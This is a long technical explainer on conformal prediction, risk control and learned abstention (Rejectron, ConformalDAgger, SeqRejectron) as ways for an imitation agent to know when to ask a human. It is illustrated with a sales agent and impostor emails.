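Coverage is also an average over situations. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who predicts, with 95 percent coverage, how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Likewise, if one email in 20 involves a contract, a sales agent with 95 percent coverage could be wrong about every contract.

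The skin-lesion data showed a milder problem. The overall guarantee held, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, which were common, and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

Vovk, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage in each situation separately without assumptions about how the right answer depends on the situation. If situations never repeat exactly, a method with 95 percent coverage in each must include each possible action in its set with at least 95 percent probability, even actions the human would never take. With ten possible actions, the average set contains at least 9.5, and the agent can act on at most about one email in 18.

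This is because a finite record cannot rule out an exception at the email the agent has just received. Suppose the representative responded differently only to that email and others almost identical to it. The calibration data would almost certainly look the same, so the agent would produce the same set. For the guarantee to hold in that case too, the set must already contain the exceptional action.

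Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, such as 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. One way to achieve it is to require 99.5 percent coverage overall, because if only 0.5 percent of all cases are misses, they can't make up more than 5 percent of any group that large. But this makes the prediction sets much bigger, and Barber and colleagues proved that no other method can do substantially better.

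These results still allow guarantees for groups that the designers choose in advance. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several such approaches as partial ways around the impossibility. In the simplest, which Vovk analyses, the designers sort the calibration examples into groups and compute a separate threshold for each. If contracts have their own threshold, coverage on contracts is at least 95 percent, regardless of how the agent does on scheduling.

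The groups can also depend on what the human did, which suits a safeguard particularly well. To decide whether "withhold the contract" belongs in the prediction set, the designers compare its score only with the scores from emails where the representative withheld one. Among requests that the representative would refuse, the set then leaves out "withhold" at most 5 percent of the time, so an agent that acts only when the set contains a single action sends the contract in at most 5 percent of those cases. This limit does not involve r, so it doesn't get worse when the agent acts rarely.

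The method needs data about rare events. At an α of 5 percent, each group needs at least 19 calibration examples before the method can exclude anything. If the representative refuses one request in 1,000 emails, collecting 19 refusals takes about 19,000 emails. Mehrtens and colleagues describe the same problem with rare diseases, and point out that designers with that much data might do better to train the model on it.

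Separate thresholds also require groups that don't overlap, but an email may both mention a contract and come from a new client. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows overlapping groups that depend on both the situation and the human's choice. The error in each group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per group, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

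None of these methods can protect a group that nobody thought of. The 5 percent of refused requests where the agent sends the contract might be the ones from the most skilful impostors. The designers could give those emails their own threshold only if they already knew how to recognise them.

### Long tasks and rare errors

Small error rates add up over a long task, as the risk of catastrophe does. An agent with a 1 percent chance of error at each of 100 independent steps makes at least one error in 63 percent of its tasks. To keep that figure below 1 percent, the error rate per step has to fall to about one in 10,000.

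Conformal prediction needs a large calibration set to be useful at a very low error rate α. The threshold is the score in position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, when the n calibration scores are sorted from lowest to highest. If n is too small, this position is past the end of the list. Barber and colleagues set the threshold to infinity in that case, which puts every action in every set, so the agent always asks. To avoid this, n must be at least 1/α − 1.

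| Tolerated miss rate (α) | Smallest useful calibration set |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 |

These are bare minimums. With 9,999 examples and an α of 0.01 percent, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. A single email where the representative did something very odd, or where somebody recorded the wrong action, could make nearly every prediction set too large for the agent to act.

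The minimum number of calibration examples also provides the guarantee only on average over calibration sets. With 9,999 independent examples and no ties, the designers' set still has a 37 percent chance of leaving the true miss rate above one in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 30,000 examples, by the rule of three. Conformal prediction removes the need to trust the model, but it does not reduce the number of examples needed to rule out rare errors.

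Ren and colleagues report that labelling 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half. At that speed, 9,999 would take 37 hours, which is feasible, while 999,999 would take 3,750 hours.

Calibrating on whole tasks stops the errors from multiplying, because α then applies to the task and not to each step. But each calibration example is now a complete task, so an α of 1 percent requires at least 99 tasks instead of 99 emails. The score also depends on the task's worst step. A longer task gives the model more chances to assign the right action a low probability, so the sets get larger and the agent asks questions more often. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks are exchangeable with the calibration tasks, which may not hold if the clients or the representative's habits change.

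### Limiting harm instead of departures

Coverage measures whether the agent acts as the human would have, not whether it does harm. If the representative would have sent a price list and the agent offers a call instead, that counts as a miss, even though the client may be just as happy. An agent that sends the contract in reply to an impostor's email seriously harms the client, but this doesn't count as a miss if the representative would have been fooled too.

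Ren and colleagues handled harmless departures by letting data labelers mark several options as acceptable. If someone asks for a soda and the table has a Coke and a Sprite, the prediction set only has to contain one of them.

A conformal guarantee puts only a loose limit on rare disasters. Suppose the representative's own choices would cause a disaster in one email in a million, and the agent departs from them in 5 percent of emails. The guarantee doesn't rule out that every departure is a disaster, so it limits the agent's disaster rate only to 5.0001 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but coverage provides no evidence of that, because it gives a leaked contract the same weight as an unnecessary phone call.

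Conformal risk control addresses this by bounding an expected loss instead of the miss rate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the designers choose a loss and a setting, λ, that makes the agent more cautious as it rises. For the sales agent, λ could be the minimum probability its preferred action must have for the agent to act without asking. The loss could be the minutes of work to repair the damage, or zero if the agent asks. Raising λ can only turn actions into questions, so it never increases the loss on any email.

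The designers then work out, for each value of λ, what the agent would have done in the n calibration emails and how much damage it would have caused. If B is the largest possible loss, they choose the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the calibration emails + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new email is then at most α. The extra B covers the case where the new email causes the largest possible loss. Suppose there are 1,999 calibration emails, the loss on any email is at most 1,000 minutes, and the firm will accept an average loss of one minute. The total loss on the calibration emails can then be at most 1,000 minutes. If the agent would have lost 1,400 minutes on those emails with λ at 0.8 and 900 with λ at 0.9, the designers can choose 0.9 but not 0.8. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

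Some losses do not fall steadily as the agent becomes more cautious. For example, a language model that answers medical questions might drop the claims it is least sure of, to limit the share of its remaining claims that are false. Dropping a true claim raises that share. Prinster and colleagues extend the guarantee to such losses under certain stability conditions, and to limits on a whole policy.

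Risk control requires information that demonstrations don't contain. The representative's record shows what happened after the representative's own emails, but the loss depends on what would have happened if the agent had sent its emails instead. Someone has to judge that for each calibration email.

The method also needs an upper limit on the loss from a single email, and a high limit requires sample sizes like those in the table. If a disaster has a loss of 1,000,000 and the firm wants an average loss of at most 1 per email, it needs at least 999,999 calibration emails. With fewer, the B term in the formula exceeds 1 by itself, so no value of λ satisfies the condition, even if the agent would have done no damage in any of them.

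## How much of a conformal guarantee survives when conditions change?

A conformal guarantee holds only if new emails are exchangeable with the calibration emails. They stop being exchangeable when clients ask different questions, the sales representative's habits change, or the agent's replies affect which emails arrive next.

*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) named one form of this problem "feedback covariate shift", in which a model's training data influence which cases it is later given, while the right answer in each case stays the same. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to agents that choose one case after another, where the shift can grow with each step. The same difficulty arises in robotics. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control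 Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that researchers had applied one leading conformal method for changing data only in settings where earlier decisions did not affect later data.

### How far can coverage fall?

The total variation distance, d, between the distributions in calibration and in use limits how much the guarantee can weaken. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. One such event is the prediction set missing the human's choice, so if a miss has probability at most α in calibration, it has probability at most α + d in use.

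A second limit on the miss rate uses B, the largest factor by which any kind of case becomes more common. Misses as a whole can then become at most B times as common, so the miss rate is at most Bα (Pournaderi, 2026, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*). This assumes that the human still makes the same choices in the same situations.

| Change after calibration | α | Limit on misses from d | Limit on misses from B |
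|---|---|---|---|
| Contract requests rise from 1% to 3% of emails | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Contract requests rise from 1% to 3% of emails | 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.03% |
| Impostors start to send 2% of emails | 5% | 7% | None |
| Impostors start to send 2% of emails | 0.01% | 2.01% | None |

In every row, d is 0.02. For rare errors, the limit from B is far better because B multiplies α, while d adds to it. Designers who know B can also calibrate at α/B to keep their original target. If B is 3 and the target is 5 percent, this takes at least 59 calibration examples instead of 19. But B is infinite when the agent meets a kind of email that was absent from calibration.

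Both limits apply to the average, so all of the extra misses can fall on the dangerous cases. If impostors start sending 2 percent of emails, the overall miss rate rises from 5 percent to at most 6.9 percent, which a manager might attribute to chance. But the agent could be wrong about every impostor, in which case it would send out 200 contracts over 10,000 emails.

The same reasoning shows how an agent's own actions reduce coverage. Suppose the prediction set would miss the representative's choice 0.1 percent of the time at each step of conversations the representative handles. The agent acts only when its set contains a single action, so a conversation goes as it would have with the representative until the first miss. By step t, at most (t−1) × 0.1 percent of conversations have diverged. Therefore d is no larger than that, and the miss rate at step t is at most t × 0.1 percent. These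 bounds add up to about five misses over 100 steps, about as many as for an imitator that errs once in 1,000 times and never recovers from its first error.

Calibrating on whole tasks, as Ren and colleagues did for their robots, avoids this problem as long as the clients and the representative don't change. If the prediction sets would miss the human's choice at any step in at most 5 percent of the human's own tasks, the agent departs from what the human would do in at most 5 percent of its tasks. The guarantee doesn't depend on what happens after that departure.

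### Measured losses

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured how the COVID-19 pandemic affected conformal prediction on a set of supply-chain records. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020 to fill in eight fields of an order, and calibrated them for 90 percent coverage on half of the records from February to July. The table compares coverage on the other half with coverage on records from after July, averaged over 50 models for each field.

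| Field | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July | Coverage after July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

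In the three worst cases, the models made wrong predictions with high confidence, and their prediction sets shrank as coverage fell sharply. This failure is especially harmful for an agent that acts when its set contains one action, because it would ask for help less often while making more mistakes.

Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but the size of the change they reported had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. A model's reliance on a single input mattered more. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied mainly on a document number, and hardly any of the document numbers in the later records had appeared in training. Across 16 tasks, including some from other fields, the loss of coverage was strongly correlated with the share of a model's predictions that depended on its most important input. That correlation was much weaker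 for neural networks, so checking for this reliance may be of little use for most imitation agents.

The pandemic was an unusually severe test. When Lee repeated the exercise with records from 2018 and 2019, the drop in coverage was 6 to 143 times smaller.

In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured a more gradual decline in a language model. They trained and calibrated Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on school mathematics problems. The model answered each question several times, and its most frequent answers formed a prediction set with a target coverage of 88 percent.

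| Test questions | Estimated d | Lowest coverage the theory allows | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, as in calibration | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Misses rose from 12 to 30 percent as the questions became less like those used for calibration. Coverage stayed above the theoretical limit each time, but this is weak support for using the limit in practice, because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated d from a few features, such as how many words the new questions shared with the old ones. Two sets of questions can match on those features and still differ in other ways.

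### Reweighting the old data

Designers who know how the mix of emails has changed can correct for it. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how in 2019, for the case that statisticians call covariate shift, where the situations change but the human would still do the same thing in each. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, give the formula. Let v be the likelihood ratio of an email, which is how common such emails are now divided by how common they were in calibration. Calibration email i then gets the weight

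vᵢ / (v of the new email + sum of v over all calibration emails).

The new email gets a weight in the same way. Its score counts as infinite, because nobody knows yet what the representative would do. The threshold is the lowest score for which the weights of all scores at or below it add up to at least 1−α.

In the earlier example, the nine calibration emails had scores from 0.05 to 0.90, which gave a threshold of 0.70 at an α of 20 percent. Suppose the two highest scores, 0.70 and 0.90, came from new clients, whose share of the emails has since grown from 20 to 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 3 for emails from new clients and 0.5 for emails from existing clients.

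If the next email comes from an existing client, each of the two new-client emails has a weight of 30 percent and every other email has 5 percent. Calibration emails with scores up to 0.70 have a total weight of 65 percent, and those with scores up to 0.90 have 95 percent. The total must reach 80 percent, so the threshold rises to 0.90. If the next email comes from a new client, all nine calibration emails together have a weight of only 76 percent, so the threshold is infinite and the agent asks.

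This weighting restores coverage on average over calibration sets, but Pournaderi and Xiang found that it makes coverage vary more from one set to another. A few heavily weighted emails can determine the threshold, much as if the calibration set were smaller.

Pournaderi (2026) calculated how much smaller the effective calibration set becomes. In one example, a group makes up 0.05 percent of the calibration data but about 1 percent of the cases in use, so its likelihood ratio is about 21. Under bounds based on the largest ratio, 10,000 calibration examples count as only about 480. Pournaderi proved that the reduction depends mainly on the average ratio among the fraction α of cases with the highest ratios. For an α of 5 percent, this average is 5.2, so the 10,000 examples count as about 1,900.

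However, the improvement arises because the group is smaller than the share of errors that the designers tolerate. This is a problem for safety because an agent that may miss 5 percent of cases can be wrong about the entire group and still meet its target. If α were 0.1 percent, the average ratio in the relevant cases would be 21 again, and the improvement would disappear.

Reweighting also can't help with impostors who first appear after calibration, because no calibration email resembles theirs. To handle them, the agent needs an abstention rule that doesn't depend on overlap between old and new situations.

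When the agent's own behaviour causes the shift, the likelihood ratios may be easier to find. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues note that an agent can compute each action's probability under its new policy and under an older policy known to be safe. If the old policy offered a discount 10 percent of the time in a given situation and the new one does so 30 percent of the time, the ratio is 3, provided the environment hasn't changed. This is harder for an imitation agent if the old policy is the representative's, because the agent is trying to learn those probabilities. Ratios also multiply over a conversation, so a ratio of 3 at each of five steps becomes 243.

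Prinster and colleagues also warn that the original coverage guarantee no longer applies when designers calibrate several policies and deploy the one whose prediction sets look best. This choice depends on the calibration data and favours policies whose risk those data happen to understate.

In principle, conformal prediction can handle any shift that the designers can describe exactly. Prinster and colleagues proved this in 2024 for any data whose joint probability density is known. The general method is impractical because it considers every order in which the data could have arrived, and 100 emails have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. They also derived practical versions for feedback shifts, but these assume that the right answer in each situation stays the same.

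### When the human may have changed too

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow both the situations and the human's choices to change. The designers fix a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration email before they see the data, usually with less weight on older emails. Coverage then falls short of its target by at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

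where wᵢ is the weight of email i. To find dᵢ, imagine swapping email i with the new email. The total variation distance between the original sequence of emails and the swapped one is dᵢ. If the emails are independent, it is at most twice the distance between the distributions that the two emails came from.

Suppose the distribution drifts by 0.0001 with every email. With 1,000 calibration emails of equal weight, coverage could fall short by up to 10 percentage points. If each email is instead weighted 1 percent less than the one after it, the maximum shortfall drops to about 2 points.

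But the discounted weights add up to only about 99, so for any α below 1 percent the agent would have to ask every time. Discounting faster reduces the loss from drift but raises this minimum α. In the example, no rate of discounting can guarantee a miss rate below about 2.8 percent. The drift would have to be about 80,000 times slower for this method to guarantee at most one miss in 10,000.

Barber and colleagues found that, on records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90 percent target for a long stretch, while their weighted version stayed close to it. Fixed weights also do not harm coverage if nothing has changed, whereas likelihood-ratio weights for a shift that never happened carry no guarantee. But designers must choose the weights without knowing how fast their clients or the representative is changing.

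In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) try to estimate the loss of coverage using new cases without labeled answers. The agent doesn't know which action the representative would choose, but it can compute a score for every possible action. If the score is one minus the model's probability, and the model gives four actions probabilities of 0.75, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, the score of the representative's choice must lie between 0.25 and 0.95. The lowest and highest scores for each email, collected over many new emails, therefore bound the distribution of the true scores, even if the representative's habits have changed.

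Correia and Louizos then measure how far the bracketing distributions are from the calibration scores using an optimal transport distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. This distance gives an upper limit on the loss of coverage, which an algorithm can lower by adjusting the calibration weights.

Their main result limits the average loss over all values of α from 0 to 1, so it provides little reassurance about an α of one in 10,000. The bracket can also be very wide. If the model gives one action a probability of 99 percent, the representative's choice could have a score anywhere from 0.01 to almost 1, and the bracket cannot show whether the model's confidence is justified. Correia and Louizos often get better results with a narrower bracket based partly on the model's probabilities, but they can't guarantee that the true scores lie inside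 it.

### Correcting after each mistake

Adaptive conformal inference requires no knowledge of the shift. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced it in 2021, and Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, describe how it works. After each prediction, the agent updates the α it uses for the next one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the human's choice and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the correction. With a target of 10 percent and a γ of 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.1 points. If αₜ starts at the target, the miss rate over 10,000 emails will be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10 percent, however the clients, the representative or the agent change.

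This guarantee permits long runs of errors. After 400 successes in a row, αₜ has risen to 50 percent and the prediction sets have shrunk. If the representative's habits then change, the agent could miss 56 times in a row before αₜ falls below zero and the sets include every action. The long-run error rate would still be on target, but one of those misses might cause a catastrophe.

Long runs of misses occur in real data. Zhao and colleagues tested a related method on Google's share price, with the true price visible only a tenth of the time. In one version, coverage averaged 90.6 percent, but the longest run of misses averaged 53 predictions. If misses were independent, the chance that a given ten consecutive predictions all missed would be about one in ten billion.

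Adaptive methods can also restore coverage by making prediction sets too large to be useful. In Lee's supply-chain data, adaptive conformal inference raised coverage for the sales group by about 72 percentage points, but its prediction sets then contained 74 to 89 percent of the 459 possible answers, so an agent using them would always ask.

An imitation agent also cannot always make the update, because the update requires the human's choice after every step and the agent sees that choice only when it asks or when the human steps in.

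### ConformalDAgger

Zhao and colleagues designed ConformalDAgger for robots that see the human's choice only some of the time. It builds on DAgger, the method of retraining on the demonstrator's corrections. The robot's actions are movements, so its prediction set is an interval around the movement it proposes, and a threshold q determines how wide the interval is. Whenever the robot sees what the human would do, it updates the threshold:

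qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ/pₜ)(errₜ − α).

Otherwise q stays the same. pₜ is the probability that the robot sees the human's action at that step, and dividing by it compensates for the missing observations. If the robot sees one action in five, each action it sees moves the threshold five times as far.

The robot asks for help when the interval becomes wider than a set limit, τ. When the human adopts a new strategy, their movements start to fall outside the interval. Each miss that the robot observes widens the interval, until it exceeds τ and the robot starts to ask. The answers provide more observations, which the designers add to the training data after the episode to retrain the robot. As the robot's predictions improve, the intervals shrink and it asks less.

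Zhao and colleagues proved that the miss rate approaches α in the long run. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and both γ and p are constant, it differs from α by at most

(1 + γ/p) / (γT)

after T steps. This can hold only on average over the times at which feedback arrives, since an unlucky robot might get none. With γ at 0.01 and p at 0.2, the limit is about 1 percentage point after 10,000 steps. After 100 steps it is 105 percentage points, which is no limit at all. A larger γ gives a tighter limit but makes the interval swing between very wide and very narrow. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work for limited periods. In their simulation a task lasted at most 100 steps, and the threshold started afresh in every episode.

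In that simulation, a robot learned from ten demonstrations to carry a cup to a target location. It then ran 15 episodes, with retraining after each, and the human changed the target midway through. The human also intervened at random on 20 percent of steps, whether or not the robot asked.

| | ConformalDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement just after the change | About 60% of steps | About 30% of steps |
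| Highest miss rate | 40% | 100% |
| Miss rate after retraining | About 20% | About 40% |

EnsembleDAgger queries the human when several networks disagree and a separate classifier predicts that the robot will act differently from the human. After the change, the robot was still in familiar situations, so networks trained on the same old demonstrations were unlikely to disagree. Cohen and colleagues' imitator could also miss such a change, because once it stops querying the demonstrator, it gets no evidence that the demonstrator has changed.

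ConformalDAgger did better than EnsembleDAgger only when the human changed. The two performed about equally well when the human kept to the same place or when the robot started from an unfamiliar position. Even after retraining, ConformalDAgger's miss rate was about twice the 10 percent that Zhao and colleagues aimed for in their other experiments.

Another test used a real robot arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. The human first gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for much more help after the switch, and after retraining it wiped in a clearer zigzag than robots trained with EnsembleDAgger or a similar method, SafeDAgger. When the human kept using straight strokes, the interval never became wide enough for the robot to ask for help.

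The results depend on τ, which Zhao and colleagues chose by trial. At the lowest value they tested in simulation, the robot asked on 70 to 80 percent of steps even before the human had changed. At the highest values, it might not ask at all after a change, and would then depend on the human to step in.

Even with a good τ, the robot can't detect a change in the human until it sees an action that it didn't ask for. If the human intervenes on 20 percent of steps, the robot has an 11 percent chance of getting no feedback in the first ten steps after a change. Until then, it continues with the old strategy. That did no lasting harm with a cup or a whiteboard, but a sales agent that keeps sending contracts after the representative has learned of an impostor could ruin the firm before the first correction arrives.

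## Can an agent learn to stop in an environment its demonstrations never covered?

Conformal methods work poorly on a kind of email that first appears after calibration, because reweighting requires old examples of it and adaptive methods adjust only after mistakes. But designers often have a batch of the new emails without the representative's answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond Perturbations* that an agent can use such a batch to decide when to abstain, even if an adversary wrote the emails.

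This problem is known as PQ learning, where P is the distribution of the training cases and Q is the distribution of the new ones. The learner gets cases from P labelled with the human's answers, along with unlabelled cases from Q, and produces a classifier and a rule for abstaining. The agent must make few errors on cases from Q and abstain on few cases from P. Q can be any distribution, but the human must answer by the same rule in both, and that rule must be among the candidates the learner considers.

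The limit on abstention applies to the old cases, P, even though the agent will work on the new ones, Q. No fixed limit on Q would make sense, because if every new email is in a language the agent has never seen, it ought to abstain every time. The limit on P partly carries over, since the abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. For example, if the agent abstains on 1 percent of ordinary emails and impostors start to send 2 percent of the total, it abstains on at most 3 percent.

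### How Rejectron decides when to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows for a choice between two actions:

1. Train a classifier that fits every labelled case.
2. Among the unlabelled cases the agent would still answer, find a rival that disagrees with the classifier as often as possible. The rival must also fit every labelled case.
3. If the disagreements make up more than a share ε of the whole unlabelled batch, abstain wherever the two disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

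Suppose the representative gives a discount on orders at or above some cut-off. In the old emails, the largest order without a discount was for 40 seats and the smallest with one was for 50. The classifier puts the cut-off at 45. Let ε be 5 percent, and let a new batch of 1,000 orders include 200 for 45 to 49 seats and 20 for 41 to 44. A rival with its cut-off at 50 disagrees with the classifier on the 200 orders, or 20 percent of the batch, so the agent will abstain on orders of that size. The best remaining rival disagrees on only the 20 smaller orders, or 2 percent of the batch, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops. The agent answers those 20 and may get them all wrong.

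El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner, which acts only where all its remaining hypotheses agree, would also abstain on the 20 orders. This rule is safer, but with a rich set of hypotheses the learner can abstain on almost everything. Rejectron uses at most 1/ε rivals, because each one removes more than a fraction ε of the batch.

The limit on errors holds because the representative's true rule fits every labelled case, so it is always available as a rival. If the classifier were wrong on more than a share ε of the cases it still answers, the true rule would disagree with it on all those errors, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The limit on abstention holds because Rejectron never abstains on a training case and its rule for abstaining, built from so few rivals, is simple. If a rule that simple accepts all the old emails, it will probably accept nearly all new emails of the same kind.

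The designers can use ordinary training to search for a rival. They label the new cases with the opposite of the classifier's answers and add the old cases with the right answers. They weight the old cases so heavily that getting one wrong can never improve a rival's training score.

### Why the unlabelled cases are necessary

If the agent doesn't have the new batch, an adversary needs to find only one mistake. Suppose the classifier is wrong about orders for 43 seats, which were rare in the old emails. Its error rate on those emails is tiny, but a client who discovers the mistake can place a thousand orders for 43 seats. Each order looks harmless by itself, so the agent can detect the problem only by looking at the orders together.

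Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. Their adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to one pixel. SelectiveNet, an existing selective classifier, got all the copies wrong, though its error rate was only 0.81 percent on a test set in which half the letters were capitals. A simple variant of Rejectron, which trains a second model to tell the new images from the old ones, kept errors low in both tests and mostly rejected the copies in one and the capitals in the other.

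The theorem holds even if the adversary sees the training data, the classifier and the algorithm before choosing the new cases. Its one restriction is that the agent sees the batch before settling its rule for abstaining, so the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who changes tactics afterwards. Newer papers, including *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) and *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026), study learners that face cases in sequence rather than in a batch.

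### What the guarantee costs in data

For a class of rules with VC dimension d, and n labelled and n unlabelled cases, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that both the error rate on the new batch and the abstention rate on ordinary cases can be kept below

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1−δ. For discount cut-offs, d is 1. With 100,000 cases of each kind and δ at 5 percent, the limit is about 1.9 percent. If the new emails had the same distribution as the old ones, the usual limit on error would be about 0.04 percent.

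Much of that difference is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes the error and abstention rates must add up to at least a constant times √(d/n), so cutting both tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. Designers can trade one rate for the other. In the discount example, limiting both rates to one in 10,000 takes nearly seven billion cases of each kind, but letting the agent abstain on 5 percent of ordinary emails reduces that to about ten million.

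Like conformal coverage, the error limit applies only on average. If impostors send 2 percent of the new emails, the agent can be wrong about 95 percent of the impostors' emails and still meet a limit of 1.9 percent.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoided the square root by giving each abstention a fixed cost, as Chow did. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the old cases, and chooses its abstentions so that the total loss is as low as possible under the worst of these rules. If an error costs 1 and a question costs c, the expected loss per case is at most

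c × (total variation distance) + (2d log₂ 3n)/n.

Suppose that a bad email takes 20 minutes to fix, a question takes one minute, and impostors send 2 percent of emails. With 100,000 cases of each kind, the expected loss is at most 1.6 seconds per email, of which 1.2 seconds comes from asking about impostors. The remaining 0.4 seconds grows in proportion to the harm an error does, so the bound is weak when errors can be ruinous. If an error is a million times as bad as a question, that part alone equals about 364 questions per email, and the bound does not show that the agent is any better than one that always asks.

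### Finding rivals in a reasonable time

Rejectron needs a training method that finds the best-fitting rule for any set of labels, including contradictory ones. For many simple classes of rules, no known algorithm does this in a reasonable time. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that a weaker learner, which tolerates errors in only one of the two labels, is enough, and proved that nothing weaker is.

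This makes PQ learning harder than ordinary learning. Conjunctions, which are rules such as "give a discount if the client is new and the order is large and the quarter is ending", are easy to learn when the training and test examples come from the same distribution. But Kalai and Kanade showed that a fast PQ learner for conjunctions would give a fast solution to an open problem in learning theory that most researchers believe has none.

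Later work avoids this problem by making assumptions about the training data. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first fast PQ learners for several basic classes, including decision trees and rules that separate cases with a straight line or plane. The training cases must follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, but the new cases can follow any distribution. The algorithm looks for regions where almost every case is new and abstains there.

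*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this to many more rules by also using the classifier's own answers when comparing old and new cases. For rules that combine s conjunctions of d yes-or-no features with "or", it reduced the exponent of d in the running time from roughly √s to roughly (log s)².

An agent can also ask the human more questions before deployment. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the training data, straight-line rules remain hard to learn even if the learner may reject the whole new batch at once. The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose its own situations and ask for the right answer. A sales agent, for example, would show the representative invented emails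 and ask how to answer them. None of these results covers large neural networks, for which designers have to hope that ordinary training finds good enough rivals.

### From single decisions to whole tasks

An imitator needs more than this, because its actions affect which situations come next. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel and colleagues extend Rejectron to multi-step tasks. The learner sees the demonstrator's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the demonstrator's situations in a new one. For example, a carmaker might have full records from its own test fleet but only dashcam footage from other cities. The footage shows where good drivers went but not how they moved the steering wheel.

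The learner produces a policy and a rule for when to stop. It should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new environment it should do almost as well as the demonstrator would have until it stops. Because only performance before the stop counts, a driving agent that stops just before a crash scores well even if the car is already skidding.

The designers could run Rejectron separately at each step, but then the errors from every step add up. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the task's length, so a task of 1,000 steps could take a million times as many as a single decision. Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by judging whole tasks. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, it works as follows:

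1. Keep every policy that matches all the recorded actions, and choose one of them to run.
2. Choose a small set of the others as validators.
3. At each step, check whether any validator would act differently from the running policy. If so, stop before acting. Otherwise continue.

The demonstrator's own policy would be the ideal validator, because the agent would then stop exactly when it was about to depart from what the human would do. Since nobody knows which of the remaining policies is the demonstrator's, the designers want a set of validators that would rarely stop the agent later than that policy would, whichever one it is.

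A small set of validators is enough. Suppose an opponent picks the demonstrator's policy at random from some distribution, and the designers draw 19 validators from the same distribution. On any given trajectory, the validators stop the agent too late only if the demonstrator's policy disagrees with the running policy before any of the validators does. Since all 20 policies came from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree, so the probability of stopping too late is at most one in 20.

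The designers don't know the opponent's distribution. But von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if they can choose validators this well for any distribution they know, a single random way of choosing validators does equally well against all of them. The number of validators in the set depends only on how often the agent may stop too late, so it doesn't grow with the length of the task or the number of policies. SeqRejectron combines several randomly drawn sets to reduce the risk from an unlucky draw.

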